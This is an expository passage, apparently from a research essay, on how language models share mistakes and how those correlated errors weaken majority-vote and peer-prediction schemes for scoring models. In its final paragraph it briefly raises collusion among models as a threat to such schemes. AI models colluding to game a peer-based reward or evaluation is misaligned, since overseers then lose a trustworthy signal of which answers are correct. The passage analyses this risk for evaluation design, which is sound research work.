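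Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

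Two studies found similar patterns in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but 98.4 per cent were answered correctly by at least one model. Peer prediction would probably have given a lower score to a model that was right on the other 14 per cent or so, where the majority vote was wrong.

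Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If the errors of m models all have correlation ρ with each other, averaging them removes only as much noise as averaging

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. At the correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for groups of models that classify statements as true or false: beyond a certain point, adding models cannot remove the uncertainty they share. The large-pool theorem does not solve this problem, because a large sample from a population with a common misconception will have the misconception too.

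The evidence is better for mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had models from different families solve each problem independently and took the most common answer. This method rivalled trained reward models, and the error that adding models could not remove was close to zero in mathematics, though not in science. Wrong answers to a mathematical problem can vary widely, which may also help explain why the scores in Qiu and colleagues followed accuracy so closely in mathematics.

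A developer could look for peers that make different mistakes, but choosing another company's model does not ensure this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. Weaker models may make more independent mistakes, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of theirs. But weak peers would miss more of what strong models find, and a model would get no reward for an insight that no peer shares.

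Qiu and colleagues propose using large, diverse groups to guard against collusion and the loss of unique insights, but call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". They also suggest including people among the participants. People would make different errors from the models, but they would have to answer questions that may be too difficult for them, and the method was meant for such questions.
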